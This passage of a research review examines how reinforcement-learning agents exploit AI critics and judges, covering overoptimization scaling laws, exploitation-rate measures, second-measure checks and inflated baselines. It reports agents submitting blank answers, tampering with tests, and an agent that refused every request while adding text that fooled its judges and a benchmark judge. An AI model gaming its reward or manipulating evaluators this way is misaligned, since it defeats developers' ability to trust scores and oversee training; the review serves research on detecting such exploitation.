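All the exploitation in the study followed deliberate seeding. Before seeding, only 19 of the model's 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 categories. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03, while the lowest exposure at which exploitation occurred in the main runs was 1.92. No exploitation occurred within 300 steps in the three control runs without seeding. The experiment therefore shows which flaw this agent exploits once it regularly produces responses in several of the categories, but not how often an ordinary agent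 would reach that point.

Other experiments suggest that some agents find an exploit without being shown it first. The half-billion-parameter agents did so in half of the MATH runs, where they learned to submit blank answers. Ordinary training data can also introduce an exploit by accident. Gupta and Joshi summarize a study in which six models first learned from another model's solutions, 1.2% of which included tampering with the tests. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true success rates collapsed.

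In the main runs, seeded patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In the six later runs, they made up only 3% to 3.8%, which is closer to the accidental case. But every run used the same small model on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and the researchers looked only for known patterns. A larger agent might find a trick that nobody has listed.

Exposure also predicts only which trick the agent learns first. In three of the six later runs, the other trick overtook the first before training ended, because the judge accepted it more often. A developer who checks an agent at step 60 and again at step 300 could find two different problems.

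Newer judges are not always safer. Of two released in 2026, one accepted a particular empty response on 85% of the problems. The other's acceptance rate was at most 1.5% for any pattern, so Lyu and colleagues didn't train against it.

### False rewards in game worlds

Agents that move around in an environment can collect false rewards too. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, trained agents in three games, using vision-language models as critics to compare the agent's recent behavior with a written instruction. These critics were much simpler than current ones because they gave a similarity score instead of reasoning about what had happened. Their scores supplemented the game's own reward, which the agent earned only on reaching a goal.

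| Reward used in training | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| With a bonus for exploring | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| With critic Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| With critic ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Agents trained with either critic did worse than agents given no extra feedback. Comparing only the two critics would have hidden this and made ELLM- look successful. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to fetch a key and leave the room, but it also collected rewards for falling off cliffs.

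Huang and colleagues tested which errors did more damage by building a critic with perfect information and corrupting it in two ways. One version withheld some of the deserved rewards, and the other added small rewards at locations that didn't deserve them. The false rewards hurt performance more. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the researchers removed a percentage of the deserved rewards but added false ones across the same percentage of the whole map. Few locations deserve a reward, so the second version probably contained many more errors.

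A stricter reward helped in some games. Huang and colleagues rewarded the agent only once for each instruction, and only when similarity was above a high threshold. They also reduced the reward for instructions that the critic often marked as completed. With Pixl2R, the score rose from 12.4 to 37.5 in Minigrid but fell from 9.4 to 8.0 in Crafter.

More capable critics have not removed the problem, since agents also exploited the general-purpose models in the SOLE-R1 robot experiments.

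### What accuracy before training can predict

A critic's accuracy is still somewhat useful as a warning. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the agent worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But the judge in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run and the more accurate of Lyu and colleagues' two related judges were both above 92%. High accuracy on ordinary answers therefore makes a real gain more likely but doesn't rule out a false one.

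A more accurate critic doesn't guarantee a much better agent. Gupta and Joshi describe a specialized answer checker that was far more accurate than a rule-based one but raised the trained agent's score by only 0.8 points. A critic's accuracy can also fall as the agent improves. In a study without reinforcement learning, one judge correctly rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a critic's errors on the agent's own responses at the start and end of training.

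Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained an agent, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The exact accuracy thresholds may therefore not apply to an agent that operates a computer or a robot.

Measuring exposure adds little computation to a training run. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses for each estimate, about 5% of what an agent produces in one of their runs. High exposure is a good reason to repair the critic before training, but low exposure is weaker reassurance because the measurement covers only the patterns that the researchers thought to test.

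## Experiments with a second measure the agent never trains on

To catch flaws in a critic that nobody anticipated, researchers can score the agent with a second measure that isn't used in training. This may be a ground-truth check, such as a simulator's record of where objects are, or a reference judge, which is a stronger model or panel of models used only for evaluation. Researchers calculate the training reward and the second measure at regular checkpoints and plot them together.

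If the training reward rises while the second measure stays flat or falls, the agent is probably learning something that only the critic rewards. The change in the gap between the two measures over time matters more than its size at any one checkpoint. When both measures are pass-or-fail, the gap equals the share of episodes the critic wrongly accepts minus the share it wrongly rejects. A critic that wrongly accepts 10% of episodes and wrongly rejects another 10% produces no gap, so researchers should also compare the verdicts episode by episode.

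### How Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the standard form of this experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to measure how far developers can optimize against an imperfect reward model before the responses get worse. Paying people to rate enough responses would have been very expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. It picked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons, and then optimized language models against the smaller models' scores.

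As optimization continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues found a formula for each of two optimization methods:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in the gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the response probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The fitted constants α and β describe the early gains and the later damage. In best-of-n sampling, the language model doesn't change. It writes n responses, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. The formula's predicted gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

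A gap between the curves can appear even if the agent exploits nothing. Suppose the reward model's score equals true quality plus an independent random error, and both have normal distributions. Choosing high-scoring responses then partly selects for lucky errors, so the expected gain in quality is only a fraction of the gain in score:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

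If the error has half the variance of quality, two-thirds of any gain in score is real, so quality lags further behind the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they observed mainly to optimization producing responses unlike those the reward model learned from, which it scores less reliably. It is therefore normal for a second measure to rise more slowly than the training reward, but a fall in that measure is a warning.

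Penalizing the agent for moving away from the starting model did not raise the gold score it could reach at a given distance. The penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

More training data for the reward model helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and derived an upper limit on the gain in true quality:

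gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread of true quality. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the limit. If p = 1, increasing M from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the part of the limit that depends on data by only about 27%. A law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments, which used best-of-n sampling and a related reweighting method instead of reinforcement learning.

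In these experiments, the gold model's score is the true objective by definition, whereas a reference judge on a real task is also imperfect. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their gold model might not match what people want, and that different reward models tend to make related mistakes. They also thought their language models were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, and warned that the formulas might fail for stronger ones.

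### Two embodied experiments with opposite results

In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) used ground truth as the second measure. Their agents found, lifted and moved objects in a simulated house, or opened apps on a simulated Android phone. The critic was a version of CLIP, an early vision-language model that measures how well an image matches a text. It compared the current image with descriptions of the agent's goal and of other possible goals. If the goal description's share of the total match exceeded a threshold, the agent received a reward of 1 and the episode ended.

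The true reward rose along with the critic's reward. A gap remained between the two, but Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget. Their curves compare the critic's reward during training with the true reward on held-out tasks, so some of the gap may come from the change of task rather than the critic's errors. Larger critics, up to 1.4 billion parameters, were more accurate on recorded episodes and produced agents with higher true rewards.

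The opposite result appears in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026). A simulated robot arm had to fit a nut onto a peg, and a modern vision-language model with eight billion parameters was used to classify each attempt as a success or failure from video. Across five runs, the reward from this model rose during training, which on its own would have suggested that the robot was learning, but the robot never completed the task. The model often classified an attempt as a success as soon as the robot had picked up the nut.

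The newer critic is a far more capable model, so general capability can't explain the difference. The tasks probably explain part of it. An open app fills the screen, and one image is enough to recognize it, but a nut held near a peg looks much like a nut on the peg, especially in a low-resolution image. Assembly is also harder to achieve by chance, so the robot had no real successes to learn from alongside the critic's mistakes. Lyu and colleagues likewise saw exploitation only on hard problems.

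Baumli and colleagues' critic may also have been harder to exploit because it had to prefer the correct goal to specific alternatives, while the robot's critic judged one instruction on its own. But similarity scores can still be exploited, as agents in Huang and colleagues' games showed. The training budget matters too. Gao and colleagues' gold score also rose before it fell, so a longer run in the simulated house might have ended differently. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

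Gumbsch and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting the critic's instructions. A second model proposed new wording, and the researchers kept the version that made the fewest false positives on clips from three demonstrations. These are the results for a task in which the robot moves a can:

| Instructions | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 0% | 0.74 |
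| Rewritten | 0% | 31.2% | 0.69 |

J fell slightly, yet agents trained with the rewritten instructions succeeded more often. This fits the earlier evidence that false positives do more damage than false negatives. The false-positive rate of zero is probably too low, because the researchers chose the wording using the same clips on which they measured it. The improvement carried over to a real robot that put a lid on a pot. In three runs, agents trained with the rewritten instructions succeeded about as often as agents trained with a hand-written success check.

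SOLE-R1's hidden success check served the same purpose as the ground truth in these two studies.

### The exploitation rate

No simulator can check answers to open-ended questions, so Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter agent to answer medical and science questions, and a separate model graded each answer against a written rubric. They compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and the strong one on 92%.

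The exploitation rate measures how much of what the agent has just gained is false. Researchers compare two successive checkpoints, here 25 training steps apart, and find every criterion that the grader credits now but did not credit before. The rate is the share of these new credits, weighted by the rubric, that all three panel judges reject:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

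Suppose a rubric for a question about headaches has five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Credited before | Credited now | Panel judges who reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends rest | 2 | Yes | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Names two warning signs | 5 | No | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 3 | No | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Gives a safe dose | 2 | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Asks about other medicines | 4 | No | No | 3 of 3 |

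The new credits have a total weight of 5 + 3 + 2 = 10. The only credit that all three judges reject is the one for explaining when to see a doctor, which has a weight of 3, so the exploitation rate is 3/10 = 30%. The rate would be 50% if two rejections were enough, so requiring all three makes the measure conservative.

With the weak grader, the exploitation rate on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On science questions, it rose from 63% to 75% with the weak grader and stayed between 19% and 28% with the strong one.

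The 65% rate covers only the latest gains, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the agent's reward was false. The agent trained with the weak medical grader did improve according to the panel. Its average panel score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the training reward kept rising.

The rate would also be above zero for an agent that had stopped changing. The agent writes a new answer at each checkpoint, so some criteria gain or lose credit by chance, and the grader wrongly credits some of them. Comparing two sets of answers from the same checkpoint would show how much of the 15% to 21% comes from this.

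Some of it may also come from the panel's own mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong grader 80 and the weak grader 75 to 76. The panel is clearly better than the weak grader, but its individual members are no closer to the experts than the strong grader is.

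HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, supports the main comparison. The untrained model scored 0.214. Training with the weak grader raised the score to 0.293 at step 200, but it fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong grader, the final score was 0.316. The paper states that the decline erased 25% of the earlier gain, but these scores imply about 20%. Each combination of grader and subject had only one training run, so chance may have affected the exact figures. The rise in exploitation is more convincing because it appeared in both subjects, and again when the researchers trained agents with 14 and 32 billion parameters on the medical questions.

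Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning signal that doesn't require a second judge. They had the agent write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In every run, this difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The signal could help a developer decide when to stop training, but it doesn't measure how good the answers are.

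### The same judges without the rubric

Even a perfect grader can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the untrained model's answers with those of the agent trained by the strong medical grader. The panel preferred the trained agent's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it did not.

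On a seven-point scale, the trained agent's answers rose 1.07 points in completeness but fell 0.85 in factual correctness and 2.91 in conciseness. They nearly tripled in length during training. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% penalized errors or unwanted content.

The size of this preference depends on what the judges were asked. In the comparison without a rubric, they were told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which describes the trained agent's weakness quite closely. The preference was also weaker on HealthBench questions, where the judges preferred the untrained model in about 57% of the cases with a clear winner, compared with 82% on the study's own questions. But all three judges rated the trained agent's answers as less accurate, so the decline is not only stylistic.

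The agent's HealthBench score rose even as judges' ratings of its overall quality fell. HealthBench used a different rubric and grading model, but it also mostly rewards answers for what they include. A second measure with the same bias as the training reward can therefore confirm a gain that would look doubtful if the question were worded differently.

### When the agent fools the reference judge too

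A reference judge can fail completely if a trick the agent learns in training also works on it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge. It scored a large set of responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models as critics to reproduce those scores. Some critics gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then used the critics to train three agents.

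Agents trained with the non-reasoning critics followed the pattern Gao and colleagues had found. Most eventually received the maximum score from the critic they trained on, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. Larger critics delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

With the reasoning critics, both scores rose. The reference judge's scores increased slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then rose sharply. Researchers would usually take these two curves as evidence that the agents had improved a great deal.

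Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from their most successful agent, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. In every one, the agent declined the user's request and added text that led the judges to rate the refusal highly. The researchers had already included warnings against such tricks in the reference judge's instructions. They then added more specific warnings, but the judge still failed to detect the pattern.

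The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which a judge compares each response with one from a baseline model. The agent had a win rate of about 90% against Gemini 2.0 Flash on creative writing, ranking above several much stronger models, but scored only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another agent, trained with a critic that compared pairs of responses, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on the hard prompts.

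The reference judge probably failed to detect the trick because the reasoning critics were trained in a first stage to imitate its written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues skipped that stage, the agents again fooled only the critic, and the reference judge's scores revealed the problem. Agents trained with critics that more closely resemble the reference judge may find flaws that the critic and judge share.

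The benchmark judge, GPT-4.1, played no part in training, but it and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI. The 90% win rate therefore doesn't show whether a judge from another company would also have been fooled.

### Which second measures are independent enough

A second measure is useful if it doesn't share the critic's mistakes. For tasks with a checkable result, the best choice is a ground-truth check of the final state. In a simulator, for example, an agent can't pass such a check by only appearing to put a nut on a peg. The check must also accept every valid solution, and many programmed checks reject some.

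An overall success rate can also hide losses on one type of task. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained language models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". Some of the judges that supplied the reward tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. One of these judges was adjusted to accept as many answers as the answer key would. A model trained with it replied "I don't know" for 42% of the former capitals it had previously known, yet its overall score against the true answers was almost the same as that of a model trained with a more lenient setting of the judge. Breaking down the results by type of question would have exposed the loss.

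For open-ended tasks, people are the best available check. Anyone who read the Llama agent's responses would have noticed that it was refusing ordinary requests. But people can also be fooled if they judge from the same information as the critic. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. People checking a robot therefore need camera angles the critic doesn't have, or a physical inspection.

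Judges from other model families are cheaper, but they are less independent than they seem. Yue and Vance compared judges from four laboratories. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. If each judge independently rejected half of the correct answers, that figure would be 50%. Agents trained on a majority vote of five judges still refused to answer questions about 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

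A panel can therefore provide stronger evidence against a gain than for one. If a panel of judges from several model families rejects what the critic accepts, as it did with the weak medical grader, the agent has probably learned to exploit the critic. If the panel agrees with the critic, both may be making the same error. Their agreement is even weaker evidence of a gain if the critic learned from one of the panel's judges.

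Giving the same judge a different question helps find flaws in a rubric, as the comparison without a rubric did, but it protects much less against text aimed at the judge itself. Arena-Hard's judge compared two responses, while Liu and colleagues' main critics scored one at a time, and such text worked in both cases. This method is best used alongside a check by people or other models.

If researchers use the second measure to choose a checkpoint, the selection bias described earlier applies to that measure too. They then need new questions, and preferably a different judge, to get a fair final score.

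Even a small human check can prevent the worst mistakes. A person who reads ten random responses will almost certainly see a trick that appears in half of them, but would need to read many more to find a rare one.

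## Re-evaluations that replace a weak baseline with a strong one

Even when researchers measure an agent's success correctly, they can overstate its gain by comparing it with a baseline that should have scored higher. If the baseline is the starting model, it may have received an unsuitable prompt, had its solutions cut off by a short output limit, or given some correct answers that the evaluation software failed to recognize. If the baseline is another training method, it may have had less tuning or compute than the new one, a bug in its code, or a weaker teacher. Repeating the runs doesn't expose these faults, because they lower the baseline's score every time, so someone has to rebuild the baseline more carefully.

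The best-documented cases come from mathematics, where an answer checker usually supplies the reward, but papers on language-model critics can make the same mistakes.

### Starting models with scores that were too low

In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on training language models to reason. Some of the methods used almost no information about the right answers. One trained the model on a single example, three rewarded the model for its own confidence, and one, *Spurious Rewards*, included rewards given at random. Chandak and his co-authors compared each paper's score for the starting model with the developer's published score or an independent standardized evaluation. In most of the papers, the starting score was much too low. In several, the trained model scored below the correctly measured starting model.

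*Spurious Rewards* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, had a starting accuracy of about 49% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured 64.3% for the same model. In *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards raised accuracy by 21.4 points, to about 70%, and correct rewards raised it by 28.8 points, to about 78%. Relative to the 64.3% baseline, the same final scores are gains of only about 6 and 14 points.

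That subtraction may understate the gain from training because it compares scores from two different evaluation set-ups. The settings that raised the starting model's score by 15 points might have raised the trained model's score too. Only testing both models in the same set-up would show whether they did, and the trained models were not publicly available. The essay therefore shows that the published gains are unreliable, but not how large the true gains were.

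One cause of the low starting score is the chat template, a fixed set of markers that separates a user's question from the reply. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the template sharply lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose basic training had not included it. When the model was then trained with various rewards, much of the apparent learning was adaptation to the template. The trained model was about as accurate as the original model had been without the template.

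### Small benchmarks and evaluation settings

AIME 2024, a popular competition benchmark, has only 30 questions, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated nine models on it 20 times each and found that a single model's score could vary by as much as 15 points. This variation comes from evaluation alone, and differences between training runs add to it.

Other choices shift the score too. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, changed accuracy by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different hardware changed it by up to 8. The choice of evaluation software usually mattered less, but one model scored 22.2% with one package and 17.7% with another. A researcher who copies a baseline's score from another paper may therefore mistake a difference in test setup for a gain.

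Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-evaluated many published models in one set-up. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting model) | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
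| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Developer's instruct version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |

The Open-RS project had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but when re-evaluated, its models were not significantly better than their starting model. On AIME 2024, Open-RS2 gained 2.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.9 points estimated from the spread across ten evaluations. DeepScaleR gained 8.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.6, and also improved on the 2025 questions. Oat-Zero and LIMR made large gains on the 2024 questions but none on the 2025 questions, which suggests that they had become better at the older benchmark rather than at mathematics in general.

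Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that, with one exception, the models that other groups trained with reinforcement learning are still worse than the developers' instruct versions, which were further trained to follow instructions. The results in their table are more mixed. LIMR scores almost twice as high as the instruct version on AIME 2024, but lower on AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

### A bug that weakened one side of the comparison

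Software bugs can lower the same baseline in many papers at once. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, investigated a series of papers on combining supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions, with reinforcement learning. The standard recipe is to fine-tune first and then use reinforcement learning. The newer methods mix the two, and their developers had reported better results than the standard recipe.

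The main bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training software often splits a batch of examples into micro-batches, adds up the gradients (the adjustments computed from each micro-batch), and then uses a component called the optimizer to make a single update. When DeepSpeed kept the optimizer in the computer's main memory, it passed on the gradients from only the first micro-batch. Training ignored the rest of each batch and gave no error message.

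Another library had a smaller bug in how it averaged the model's errors. It averaged the errors within each mini-batch and then averaged the results, without weighting them by the number of tokens. If one mini-batch has 100 tokens with an average error of 2 and another has 900 tokens with an average error of 1, the correct average is 1.1, but this method gives 1.5.

The imitation baseline averaged 48.3% on six benchmarks with both bugs present. Fixing only the averaging bug raised it to 49.1%, fixing only the DeepSpeed optimizer bug raised it to 53.4%, and fixing both raised it to 54.0%. Each figure is the mean of three runs, with a standard deviation below one point. An independent implementation scored 53.8%, which is good evidence that the repaired code was correct. The mixed methods ran on software without the DeepSpeed bug, so that bug lowered only the baseline's score.

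A poorly tuned baseline similarly inflated the lead of SRFT, another mixed method. Its developers had trained their imitation baseline with a tenth of the learning rate other groups used. Limozin and colleagues reproduced that baseline at 48.3% and raised it to 53.8% with the usual settings. SRFT scored 55.9% on the same tests, so its lead shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1. The SRFT paper had reported 49.7% for the baseline, a lead of 6.2 points.

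After the repairs, the standard sequence averaged 57.0% on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 3.8 points above the best mixed method. SRFT still led on tests outside mathematics, by 62.5% to 59.9%. Extra compute doesn't explain the mathematics result, because a shortened version of the standard sequence scored 55.6% with less computation than either mixed method the researchers retrained.

A re-evaluation can also underestimate the methods it criticizes. Limozin and colleagues retrained a mixed method called LUFFY only once, and it scored 46.3%, compared with 50.1% in the original paper. Their conclusion still holds because the repaired baseline also beats 50.1%. Their largest margin, 22.2 points with a Llama model, is less certain because the best competitor's score came from a paper that used a different prompt. They also note that none of these papers tried mixed training on a model that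 had already completed a proper imitation stage, so it might still help there.

### Imitating the critic

A strong language model that can grade an agent's answers can also supply answers for the agent to copy. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested whether grading is the better use of the model.

At the time, many agents first imitated answers from GPT-3.5 and then learned from the preferences of a stronger critic, such as GPT-4. An improvement in the second stage could come from learning by feedback, or simply from access to a stronger model. Sharma and colleagues separated these by training several base models in three ways on the same user instructions:

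- imitating GPT-3.5's answers to all the instructions
- imitating GPT-3.5 on 10% of the instructions, then learning from the critic's preferences on the other 90%
- imitating the critic's own answers to all the instructions

In the preference stage, the critic compared an answer from the agent with one from the teacher, and training made the agent more likely to give the preferred answer. The researchers then measured how often an evaluator preferred each trained agent's answers to those of an older GPT-3 model on 805 other instructions.

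Training a model on feedback usually raised this win rate by more than 10 points compared with training it to imitate GPT-3.5. But imitating the critic worked as well as feedback or better for every base model, whether the critic was GPT-4 or Claude. When an agent first imitated the critic and then learned from its feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. Most of the improvement that earlier papers credited to feedback therefore seems to have come from replacing a weak teacher with a strong one.

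The evaluator was the same model as the critic and had the same instructions, which should have favored the agents trained on the critic's feedback. But a language model may also rate answers in its own style more highly, which would have favored the imitators. An evaluator from a third developer, or human raters, would have made a cleaner test.

Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a simplified example of 100 possible answers ranked by quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Even a perfect critic can only choose among the student's attempts, which include few good answers, so the student learns more by copying the teacher. Feedback could work better than copying if the student sometimes produced answers better than the teacher's.

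The experiment gave the agents little chance to surpass their teacher, because the critic judged a fixed set of answers collected once. In a GRPO loop, the agent keeps making new attempts as it improves, so it has more chance to do so. The study is therefore strong evidence against the feedback pipelines common in early 2024 but weaker evidence against the loops used now.

Later results in mathematics support imitation as a baseline, but also suggest that reinforcement learning can add to it. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained to imitate the reasoning of larger models improved more consistently than models trained with reinforcement learning. Limozin and colleagues first trained models to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and reinforcement learning then added another 4.8 points for Qwen and 9.8 for Llama. Their reward came from known answers, so the result doesn't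 show that a language-model critic would have added as much.

### When judging is easier than acting

Imitating the critic is a weak baseline if the critic is bad at the task. *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (Zhong, Misra and colleagues, 2024) compared imitating GPT-4's actions with learning from its feedback in three environments: household chores described in text, simple science experiments, and navigation through street images.

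The agents first learned from recorded demonstrations. In one condition, GPT-4 then chose actions for the agent to imitate. In the other, GPT-4 read 20-step stretches of the agent's own attempts and listed the steps that had helped. A small feedback model learned to reproduce these judgments, and the agent imitated the actions of its own that this model approved. This is imitation learning filtered by a critic, not reinforcement learning. GPT-4 could write up to 100,000 tokens in each condition.

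| Percentage of tasks completed | Household | Science | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 acting by itself | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Agent trained on demonstrations only | 62.6 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| Agent that also imitated GPT-4's actions | 56.0 | 39.0 | 58.0 |
| Agent that also learned from GPT-4's feedback | 64.1 | 47.1 | 59.7 |

The trained agents' scores are means of three runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.7 points. Training with feedback beat imitating GPT-4 by 8.1, 8.1 and 1.7 points in the three environments. In the first two, most of that gap exists because imitating GPT-4 made the agent worse. The agent trained only on demonstrations is a better baseline for measuring the value of feedback, which added 1.5, 1.3 and 2.2 points to its scores.

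The token limit also favored feedback. GPT-4 could judge 20 steps by writing a short list, but it had to write something for every step when choosing actions. This is a fair advantage if output tokens are the main cost, but the limit didn't count the text GPT-4 had to read.

These results are compatible with those of Sharma and colleagues. In their experiments, GPT-4 wrote much better answers than the student models, so its answers were worth copying. In these environments, GPT-4 completed almost none of the tasks but could still recognize a useful step. Current models are far better in such environments, so imitation might well do better in the same comparison today.

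### Training on random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* is the source of the random-reward result described earlier. It tested several other rewards too, and Chandak and colleagues quote these gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500:

| What earned the reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The right format, whatever the answer | 16.4 |
| A known wrong answer | 24.6 |
| The model's own most common answer | 26.5 |
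| The correct answer | 28.8 |

Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers, a negligible difference. If a language-model critic had produced a gain of 25 points here, readers would probably have credited its judgement, but random rewards alone produced 21. Only about 7 of the 29 points depended on rewarding correct answers instead of random ones.

### Rival explanations for the random-reward gains

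The template results show that a poor starting evaluation is part of the explanation. But random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy in the experiments by Wu and colleagues too, and did not help a Llama model trained in the same way.

Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to contamination, meaning that the model's original training text included benchmark problems. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest more than half the time and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8% of the problems and answered 2.4% correctly. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none and answered only 2% correctly. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that such training causes the model to retrieve stored answers instead of working them out. According to Gupta and Joshi, the random-reward gains also largely disappeared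 on AIME 2025.

To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems and trained the model on them. Accurate rewards, which included partial credit for near misses, improved its scores steadily. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step problems. This fits the contamination account, but the new problems differed from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. If random rewards help only when a model already solves most of the problems, they would also fail on long calculations that the model had not memorized.

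Another explanation is clipping, GRPO's limit on how much an update can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability and so never restrains it. Random updates might therefore strengthen the model's existing tendencies, including useful ones. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Performance often improved when they removed the limit and sometimes declined when they kept it, so clipping is unlikely to be the main cause.

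Chen and colleagues suggest instead that random rewards do less harm to models that are already strong. They calculate that when rewards are random, the average loss in the push towards correct answers is c(G − c)/G for a group of G attempts with c correct. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when 8 attempts are correct and 1.75 when 14 are.

The formula also gives 1.75 for two correct attempts, so it doesn't favor strong models by itself, though the researchers add an argument about the kinds of error involved. A larger problem is that the loss equals the entire push that accurate rewards would have provided, so on average random rewards push correct answers neither up nor down. The calculation may explain why training disturbs strong models less, but it doesn't explain where an improvement comes from.

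Their evidence against contamination also has weaknesses. With random rewards, the MATH-500 score of a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6%, then collapsed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the models behind it were contaminated too. The starting score of 65.6% may also have been too low, since the much smaller R1-Distill-1.5B scored 84.9% when Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated it with a generous output limit.

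### Random rewards across many runs

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive set of random-reward runs. They used newly generated arithmetic word problems and OLMo-2, a seven-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints from its original training. For each checkpoint, they trained four agents with correct rewards and eight with random ones, for 500 steps each.

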